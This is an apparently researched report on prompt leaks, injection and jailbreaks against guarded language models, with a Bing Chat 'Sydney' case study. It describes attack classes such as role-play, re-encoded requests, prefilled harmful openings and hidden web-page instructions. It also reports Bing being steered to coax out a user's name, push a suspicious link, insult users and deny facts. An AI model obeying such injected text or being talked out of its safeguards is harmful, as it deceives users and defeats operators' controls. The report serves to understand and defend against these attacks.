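# Leaked system prompts and injected commands: what a prompt can restore in a guarded language model

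## What a guarded model is and where its restrictions sit

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies that build them hold back some of what the models can do, such as helping someone break into computer networks, assisting with dangerous biology, or talking in a way the company finds embarrassing. A model with such restrictions is a guarded model. This report is about whether text alone can bring back what a developer has made a model withhold.

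People have publicly tried to get past models' restrictions with prompts since at least 2022. Their results have varied widely, and much of the variation comes from where the restriction sat. Some restrictions are sentences that the model reads along with the rest of its input. Others are in the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that encode its knowledge and abilities), in separate software around the model, or in a decision not to offer the model at all.

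### How a chat request is put together

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes the conversion. The software starts with a list of messages, each labeled with a role: "system" for directives on how to behave, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. It joins the messages in order, adding marker tokens to show where each begins or ends. The model then predicts one token after another until it produces a marker that means stop. A model trained for chat still works this way, so if the software leaves off the last marker, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

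OpenAI (2025) published the full layout for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter). In one example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The text sequence opens with a short message giving the model's identity and the date. Next come instructions from the operator, the business or programmer building a product on the model, which set a friendly tone and list the tools the model may call. Most people mean this part when they say "system prompt", the text that a developer or operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The user's question follows, and the model continues the sequence with a call to a weather service. Outside software runs the call, adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the end of the sequence, and feeds the whole sequence back to the model so it can continue. Any web page or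 PDF that the system looks up also becomes part of the sequence. By the time the model answers, the sequence contains text from OpenAI, the operator, the user and the weather service, along with the model's own working notes.

When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models are supposed to put the system message first, then the operator, then the user, with tool results last. The model has learned to apply this ranking, but nothing in its mechanism enforces it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The paper contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can mark a value as data and the engine will then never run it as a command. Language models have no equivalent. OpenAI concedes a similar limit in an example that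 involves no attacker. A prompt asking for a shopping list in a fixed format will influence the output without guaranteeing it, so a programmer who needs the guarantee has to enforce the format with separate code.

### Persona, willingness and capability

Press accounts of "unlocked" models tend to run together three things that text can change to very different degrees.

A persona or style is how the model presents itself through its name, tone and mannerisms. In an example from Hugging Face, the system prompt asks for replies in the style of a pirate. Asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model answers "none" in pirate slang. Without the pirate instruction, it would presumably have given the same answer in plainer English. Setting a persona is an ordinary use of a system prompt, so it is unsurprising that other text can set a different one.

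A model's capability is what it can do under some input, whether or not it normally does it. Its willingness is whether it answers a request that it could answer. Two Anthropic releases show how much the two can differ. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 far outperformed an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards passed such requests to Opus 4.8 to answer.

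Fable 5's results on those tests badly understate what its weights can do. Anthropic, its developer, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. That describes the product fairly but is wrong about the weights, which are the same as those of Mythos 5. The safeguards suppress a capability that the model still has, by stopping the system from showing it.

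A model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to do the task and may give a confident wrong answer instead. To show that a prompt has recovered a capability, someone has to check that the output works. If they claim the result is dangerous, they also have to check whether weaker models or a search engine would have supplied it anyway. Anthropic's proposed scale for grading such incidents lists this comparison first, under the name "capability gain".

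### Five places for a restriction

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they control. Attackers with query access can send text to the model. Those with resource control can alter a document or web page that the model will later read. Those with model control can change the weights, either because the developer has released them or through a service that offers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. An attacker limited to text has query access and sometimes resource control. What that attacker can achieve depends on the model's restrictions.

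**An instruction in the system prompt** is the easiest restriction to add. An operator writes a sentence, and it applies from the next request. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the security group OWASP, describes a hypothetical bank chatbot whose prompt includes the customer's daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker's text enters the same sequence as that restriction. The attacker cannot delete the bank's sentence but can add text that changes what the model does with it, and can often get the model to recite it. NIST cites an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of system prompts for some pairings of model and dataset. Keeping the prompt secret adds little protection anyway, since a patient user can work out most of the rules by watching how the assistant behaves. OWASP therefore advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret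 or a security control, and to enforce anything that matters, such as the bank's limit, in software outside the model.

**Refusal training.** Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, which gives it both wanted and unwanted abilities. They then train it on example answers and human ratings to decline certain requests. The trained model will refuse to write a phishing email even if the system prompt is empty. Prompts cannot change the model's weights, so the training is still present at the start of every conversation. But attackers choose the input, and a request unlike anything in the refusal training may get through. Attackers with model control can remove the refusals more directly through fine-tuning, as NIST notes. This suggests that refusal training often leaves the underlying ability intact.

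**A safety classifier with a fallback.** A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A fallback sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged setting them to err on the side of caution. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the same question normally, presumably because the classifier had changed and not because the model had learned about proteins.

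An attacker can influence a classifier only through the text it reads. Persuading the main model achieves nothing if the classifier blocks the exchange, so the attacker needs wording that gets past both. This is harder but still possible. Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick classifiers, and NIST warns that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. The fallback adds a further limit, because an attacker who manipulates the substitute model can get only what that model is capable of producing. The substitute for biology requests to Fable 5 is now Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5.

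A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns a subject, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately left cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5. If an ability really is absent, no prompt can recover it, though an attacker can still paste the missing material into the prompt and ask the model to work with it. But it is hard to know that an ability is absent, because training data without cybersecurity tasks can still include other texts that touch on the subject. Anthropic evidently does not rely on the omission alone, since exchanges with Opus 5 that its checks flag as cybersecurity risks still fall back to Opus 4.8. Unlearning has a weaker record. NIST reports attacks that extracted data a model had supposedly unlearned. Filtering also has a drawback, since a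 model that has never seen harmful content may be worse at recognising it.

**Withholding the model.** On September 30, 2026, Google said it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The public then can't send the model prompts, and the remaining risks are of another kind, such as stolen accounts or a careless partner. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5 from the public, but anyone with a Fable 5 account was using the same underlying model with classifiers in between. The company had therefore withheld only access to that model without the classifiers.

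Developers usually layer several of these. They also monitor for misuse after the fact. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring as parts of one defence. This layering makes incidents harder to interpret, because "the model was jailbroken" does not show which layer failed or whether the others were switched on.

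### Leak, injection and jailbreak

People also confuse three terms for attacks by text, and an invented shoe shop can show the differences. The shop's checkout is ordinary software, but its website also has an assistant that runs on a general model from a large developer. The system prompt tells the assistant to be cheerful, to help with sizes and deliveries, and not to discuss discounts.

A **prompt leak** occurs when someone gets the assistant to disclose a system prompt that was meant to stay hidden. A customer might learn this way that there is a rule about discounts, but the rule still applies. MITRE's *System Prompt*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats such discovery as preparation, in which the attacker finds out what the system can do and looks for a way around its guardrails.

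**Prompt injection** is text from a user or an outside document that the model obeys as if it came from the operator. For example, someone might post a review of a pair of boots that includes a false notice from the shop's management, saying that discounts are now open for discussion. When another customer asks about the boots, the assistant fetches the review and starts talking about discounts, though this customer has done nothing unusual. This injection is indirect because it comes through a document. David C gives another example, a job applicant who hides text in a CV to sway a recruiter's screening software. If a user typed the false notice into the chat box, the injection would be direct.

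A third customer uses a roundabout request to get the shop's assistant to write a phishing email, which the developer had trained the model to refuse. This is a **jailbreak**, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. The shop's rule played no part, and the same request might well have worked on the model outside the shop's assistant. A *universal* jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of one narrow case.

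Sources define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, insisted that the two are distinct (Willison, 2024). Under the definitions quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. NIST counts system prompts among the restrictions that a jailbreak can defeat, so by its definition a customer who persuades an assistant to discuss discounts against its system prompt has also jailbroken it. Willison's distinction is more useful for comparing incidents because it identifies whether the operator's or the developer's restriction failed.

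None of the three customers has obtained a discount. If the system prompt contains no discount code, an assistant that now discusses discounts can only invent one, which the checkout will reject. If the shop had written its staff code into the prompt, the leak alone would have revealed it.

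## The known classes of prompt attack and why they work

Public catalogues sort attacks on language models differently. NIST separates direct from indirect prompt injection, then considers the attacker's goal, such as obtaining private data or disabling a service. OWASP has one broad entry for prompts that change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Sorting attacks by the weakness they exploit is more helpful for understanding what a prompt can restore, and it puts seven well-documented classes into four groups.

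### Seven classes of attack

Two classes exploit the fact that a model receives all its text in one sequence. In an *override of instructions*, the attacker presents some text as newer or more authoritative than the operator's, sometimes by imitating a system message. *Instructions hidden in documents*, such as those that reached Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, are also called indirect prompt injections. The victim is often the user, who may not notice the attack because attackers can put the text in parts of a page that people do not see.

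Two more classes of attack set the model's training to be helpful and fluent against its training to refuse. In *role-play and false context*, the attacker asks for the forbidden answer as a character's speech, or invents circumstances in which it would be acceptable. Software finds *machine-searched strings* by trying many character sequences and keeping those that make a compliant answer more likely. The strings may be meaningless to people, and NIST notes that prompts found automatically on one model may also work on others.

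*Disguised or re-encoded requests* exploit gaps in refusal training. The attacker writes the request in a cipher, another language or an unusual format that the model can read but in which it has had little or no training to refuse.

The remaining two classes depend on length. *Gradual escalation* starts with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden one over many turns, so that no single message looks alarming. Researchers first did this by hand and then automated it with a second model. *Flooding a long context with examples* fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Length can weaken a restriction even without such examples. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, found that models generally broke system instructions more often when more harmless conversation separated the instruction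 from the conflicting request.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work. It proposes two causes, one of which is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction, or by producing text that would be very unlikely to follow what came before. The model sometimes fails to refuse such requests.

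To test this, Wei and colleagues compared attacks with altered versions of the same attacks. GPT-4 answered 22% of a set of harmful requests when the prompt pushed it to open cooperatively, but only 6% when the prompt asked for a neutral greeting instead. Prompts with rules against the usual wording of a refusal succeeded 25% of the time, but none succeeded when the rules were reversed. The instructions therefore had to discourage refusal, and an odd format alone was not enough.

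The other cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's original training text includes ciphers, rare languages, file formats and much else. Refusal training uses a far smaller and more ordinary set of requests. If a request takes a form that only the original training covered, the model understands it but has not learned to decline it.

The main experiment used 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The attacker could only type into a chat, without changing the system prompt, and the researchers judged the answers by hand. These are the shares of requests that got an on-topic answer:

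| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Re-encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on re-encoded requests because it could not read most of them. GPT-4's greater ability let it read them, which created a weakness that the smaller model lacked. None of the role-play attacks worked on Claude, probably because its training targeted that class. Claude refused even a harmless request presented in the same way, but other attacks still worked.

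The bottom row favors the attacker because it counts a success if any of 28 attempts works. The scoring also did not check whether the answers were accurate. Wei and colleagues thought the answers often looked informative, but strictly speaking the experiment measured whether the attacks restored the model's willingness to answer, not its capability.

They also argued that larger models would not solve either problem. The refusal training then in use also penalised a model for moving too far from its original way of continuing text, so the trade-off was part of the training objective. A larger model also understands more kinds of input, and each kind needs its own refusals. A filter cannot judge a message it cannot decode, so safeguards would have to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

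The evidence for the two causes was indirect because the researchers could not inspect the training or weights of commercial models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were poorly understood.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Google's Gemma-7B. Llama began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

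The base version of Llama, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with one of these stock refusal phrases, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model learns that pattern from ordinary writing.

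This gives training a shortcut. A model chooses each token in light of the ones before it, so the probability of a whole harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the answer. Training can push the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone, which leaves the model as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once one has begun. To see whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at every position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

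They attribute this to the training examples. People who write sample refusals do not write answers that start to help and then stop. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal also seldom produces a harmful opening in training, so training has little to penalise.

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama's chat version completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. This attack requires control over the model's output, which anyone running an open-weight model has and Anthropic's API also offered at the time. An attacker who can only type prompts has to get the model to produce such an opening itself. Machine-searched strings do this, because the search usually aims to make an agreeable opening more likely.

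The shallowness of refusals also helps explain why fine-tuning removes them so fast. After six small updates on 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the biggest changes were again in the opening tokens. Six updates can hardly have taught the model much about the subjects of the requests, so most of the content of its answers must have come from knowledge it already had.

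Further training can at least partly repair the flaw. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Machine-searched strings still worked 18.4% of the time on the same set of instructions, down from 36.5%. The model became only slightly less useful for ordinary requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the refusals.

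*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer further into a harmful answer, when read at the marker tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training refusals in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. Shallow refusals seem to result from particular training methods, not from an unavoidable property of language models.

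### The instruction hierarchy

Deeper refusals would do little to help the operator of the shoe shop's assistant enforce a rule against discussing discounts. Discussing discounts is harmless, so refusal training does not cover it. The rule holds only if the model gives the system prompt more weight than the customer's messages.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to rank instructions by source, much as the gpt-oss models now do. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher ones. For example, a car dealer's AI assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not become a gardening adviser or sell a car for a dollar because a customer tells it to.

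OpenAI later added a level for developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting policy as a procedure on sets. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the sources from highest rank to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source *i* would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

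Suppose the system message requires English and the user wants fewer than 50 words. A short English answer satisfies both, so the model should give one. If the user instead demands French, no answer satisfies both, and the model should ignore the user's demand. Training can only make the model's output resemble what this procedure would produce.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, with the largest gain in protecting the system prompt from extraction. Resistance to jailbreaks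 rose by more than 30%, even though the researchers had deliberately left them out of the training.

They also tried writing the hierarchy into the system message without changing the model's training. This worked much less well. The written ranking is just more text in the sequence, and a model that does not already prioritise the system message is not especially likely to follow an instruction there to do so.

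The trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

### What the hierarchy gains and where it fails

Early independent results were poor. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of incompatible formatting rules, one in the system message and one from the user, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The models could follow such rules one at a time in roughly 75% to 91% of cases. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system's rule only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the model that it must always follow the system's rule helped some models, but the best result was only 63.8%. The user messages were ordinary requests that conflicted with the system's rule and used no attack technique.

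More recent models do far better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's request over instructions in tool results in 69.6%. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction planted in a tool result, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4%. A model that did well on one kind of conflict could also do much worse on the other, as Grok 4.20 did, scoring 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool results.

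Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. Against users, models kept to permitted topics 93.8% of the time but obeyed a complete ban on tool use only 53.2% of the time. Against planted instructions, they were better at refusing to disclose information (80.3%) than at keeping the required language or format (49.8%). A planted instruction that changes an answer's wording has still affected the output, though an operator could reasonably care more about disclosure. Planted instructions to misreport what a document contains succeeded more than half the time.

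Firmer wording in the system prompt helped many models. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to reject attempts to override a rule, average compliance with the rule against conflicting user instructions rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A detailed warning about planted instructions raised average compliance against conflicting instructions in tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%, but barely changed Qwen's score. A prompt can therefore reinforce a ranking of instruction sources learned in training, but does little for a model without one.

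Kariyappa and Suh, of the chip company NVIDIA, studied where models go wrong when instructions conflict. A model has to identify the relevant instructions, decide which one takes priority, and write an answer that follows that decision. Failures to identify the instructions became more common as more conversation separated them. In one test, the system prompt asked Google's Gemma 4 for English only, and a later message asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. Yet when the researchers asked the same model directly whether the instructions conflicted, its answers were almost perfect. Other failures occurred at the writing stage. In one case, a model's reasoning correctly noted that a secret code must not appear in the answer, but the answer included the code in a summary of the model's instructions.

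Better training can close some of these gaps. Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between instructions that a short program could grade, while a second model kept producing new attacks against it. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on OpenAI's own fixed test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%, but on an outside test it rose only from 88% to 91%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the model behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time after training, down from 6.6%. By OpenAI's measure, users liked the trained model's answers slightly less.

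They then paid 127 people to attack the model, offering shared bounties of usually $510 and letting them refine each attempt. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check on the output lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1%. The improvement is large, but the trained model scored 100% on a fixed test and paid amateurs still beat it too often for it to meet a bank's security needs.

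Defences that work against fixed attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper cited by Guo and colleagues. Kariyappa and Suh found the same pattern when they had the model check its inputs or drafts for conflicts. Their defence cut GPT-5.3's failures by 86% on fixed attacks and 45% on adaptive ones. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) continues the work on training by generating examples from pairs of text-processing instructions, running a program for each instruction to produce the right and wrong answers.

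### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

In December 2025 David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection may never go away, comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010. It is now rare because programmers learned to mark user input as data, a fix that language models do not allow. On this view, training a model to rank its inputs, or highlighting some of them as data, tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a system that has none built in.

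An example from Kariyappa and Suh suggests that the problem goes beyond how models are built. A stranger emails to ask when a company will release its next product. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the assistant only has to report the question, but if the user has asked it to answer them, the question becomes a request to act on, and one that may conflict with the operator's rule against sharing project details. The email therefore can't be reliably labelled as data or instruction in advance. Database programmers don't have this problem, because a customer's surname is data whatever the query.

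David C's argument is about guarantees, so even a 100% benchmark score does not refute it. A perfect score on a fixed list of attacks shows only that those attacks failed. A low failure rate may be good enough for most products, but an attacker can keep trying and may need only one success in a thousand attempts.

David C recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm that confusion can do. One rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the tools a stranger could be trusted with. Ordinary software enforces the limit, because persuasive text does not change its behaviour. For tasks that need different levels of access, OWASP similarly recommends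 using several agents, each with only the permissions its part requires. Operators can also log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

These designs make assistants less useful. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything after reading a stranger's email needs a person's approval to reply to it. But the designs address much of the worry about injection, because its worst results are usually actions, and software can block an action whatever the model has written.

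Restricting a model's tools helps much less against jailbreaks. When a user persuades a model to explain something dangerous, the explanation itself is harmful, and there is no tool to take away. The developer then has to rely on safety classifiers or on keeping the knowledge out of the model.

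## Bing Chat, 2023: a suppressed persona brought back by injected text

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new version of Bing with a chat assistant that could search the web (Microsoft, 2023). The assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release publicly under that name until March. Within ten days, testers had extracted the assistant's hidden instructions, and Microsoft had limited conversations to five exchanges because of what the assistant wrote in longer ones. By the end of April, text on a web page could bring back the persona that Microsoft had tried to suppress.

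Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safeguards, lists what the model received with each request: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's term for a system prompt. Classifiers checked search queries, chat messages and the model's answers for harmful content. If they flagged something, Bing could withhold its answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests, so from the start Bing's restrictions were in the metaprompt, the classifiers and the model's training.

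### The hidden rules and the name Sydney

Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, got the assistant to recite part of its metaprompt by typing a short request. Willison (2023) posted an extract on February 9. The rules referred to the model as Sydney but required it to identify itself as Bing Search. They barred it from writing jokes, poems and other creative content for influential politicians, activists and heads of state. They also required it not to disclose the name Sydney and to decline any request to reveal or change the rules, which were "confidential and permanent".

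A model can invent plausible rules, so a recited prompt is not proof of a real one. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* reported only that the codename was "apparently" Sydney. A second user soon obtained the same rules, which made invention less likely. Microsoft then confirmed to The Verge that the rules and the codename were real, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. Caitlin Roulston, a Microsoft spokesperson, said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had begun testing that feature in India in late 2020.

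This was a prompt leak obtained by direct injection. It broke only the rule about secrecy and revealed nothing about what the model had learned in training.

### Long conversations and the turn limit

Liu was trying to get past a restriction, but other testers saw strange behaviour just by talking to the assistant. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the assistant repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* quotes a conversation in which the assistant told a married user that the couple did not love each other. In another, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and that a film already in cinemas had not come out.

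Similar behaviour may have appeared before the launch. Fortune found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated November 23, 2022, from a user in India who said a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but they resembled those testers received in February.

After the first week, Microsoft wrote in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift from the tone it had designed. It suggested two causes: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The first cause fits Kariyappa and Suh's later finding that models follow system instructions less reliably as the conversation after them grows longer. The second would help explain why arguments with the assistant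 escalated. Microsoft added that most people would never see this behavior because it took a lot of prompting to produce.

On February 17, in another post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The session cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble.

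In *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft later described the cause as "a handful of cases" and acknowledged that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. The company had tested GPT-4 extensively before the launch, including without added safeguards, but members of the public found the problem by chatting for up to two hours.

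Users could not talk the assistant out of the cap, because it did not rely on the model following an instruction. In that respect it was much stronger than the rule about the name Sydney. But it only ended conversations before the unwanted behaviour was likely to appear, and did not change the model's weights.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar. If the user allowed it, the assistant could read the open page and answer questions about it. This exposed the assistant to instructions hidden in the page.

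Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named this weakness indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Until then, most people discussing prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers tested Bing Chat by using Edge to open pages stored on their own computers, so that no other user could come across the planted text.

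The hidden instructions steered the assistant, usually for the rest of the session. In one test, the researchers' planted text instructed it to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but did not supply the questions it went on to ask. The user, played by a researcher, asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link that could have passed the name to an attacker.

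Other tests interfered with Bing's main job of finding and summarising information. The assistant denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When told to avoid *The New York Times*, it described the newspaper as discredited and searched for evidence. One article it cited, about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge, had no bearing on the claim.

Bing's filters were much less effective against text on a web page than against text typed into the chat box. When a user typed a known kind of jailbreak, Bing ended the conversation, but the model complied when the same kind of text came from a page. According to Microsoft, its classifiers examined queries, chat messages and answers. Its content filters also covered search results, but a filter for violent or hateful material is unlikely to block a page that only tells an assistant how to talk.

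Bing's answer filter still partly worked. When the model began to answer a plainly dangerous question after the injection, Bing deleted the reply midway, but the model stayed in its new character for later replies.

Greshake and colleagues reported that the planted text often worked on the first attempt and across Bing's different chat modes, but they chose examples to show what was possible and did not measure how often the attacks succeeded. They ran their most alarming demonstrations, such as an instruction that spread itself from one email assistant to another, on mock applications they had built, not on Bing.

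They also did not show that Bing would obey a page found through an ordinary web search, since that would have meant publishing the planted text. A harmless test by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that public pages could have an effect. Narayanan added white text to an online biography, asking Bing to mention cows. A biography that GPT-4 later generated said that Narayanan had won several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows", according to MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023).

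### "Bring Sydney Back"

At the end of April 2023, Cristiano Giardina published a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which Wired covered the following month. The page contained about 160 words that a visitor was unlikely to notice. When someone opened it in Edge and let the sidebar read it, the assistant took those words as instructions and began to reply as Sydney. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, Giardina made the site to draw attention to indirect prompt injection and to let people talk to a less constrained bot.

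Visitors to the site wanted Sydney and had to turn on page access to get it, so nobody was deceived. The injected text reached the model the same way in the tests by Greshake and colleagues, but there the user would not have known that the page contained instructions.

The turn limit prevented the long conversations that had been needed in February to move the assistant away from its intended tone. But the page supplied enough text to shift the tone before the visitor had typed a question, so the limit did not prevent the change.

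### What the hidden text recovered

The page brought back a persona and some willingness to depart from Microsoft's instructions. Nothing in the public record suggests that it brought back knowledge or skill that the ordinary assistant lacked. Sydney could be rude, affectionate or dramatic, but this required no new knowledge, and its answers were sometimes less accurate than Bing's normal ones, as in the argument over the year.

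The experiments by Greshake and colleagues come closer to recovering something that safeguards were holding back, because the model started to answer a question it should have refused. This shows a change in what the model would answer, but it is not evidence of a dangerous capability, since Bing deleted the answer and the paper does not assess its quality. In the other tests on Bing, the assistant used functions that every user already had, such as searching, summarising and writing links, but the attacker gained control over what they were used for.

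It is less clear which part of the system could still produce the persona after Microsoft suppressed it. Gizmodo argued soon after the cap that Microsoft could train the word "Sydney" out of the assistant's replies "but you can't kill Sydney". The argument has some merit, because the hostile manner had first appeared without anyone asking for it, so the model, its metaprompt or the two together must already have tended to produce it. If the tendency was in the weights, the page only had to outweigh the instructions suppressing it.

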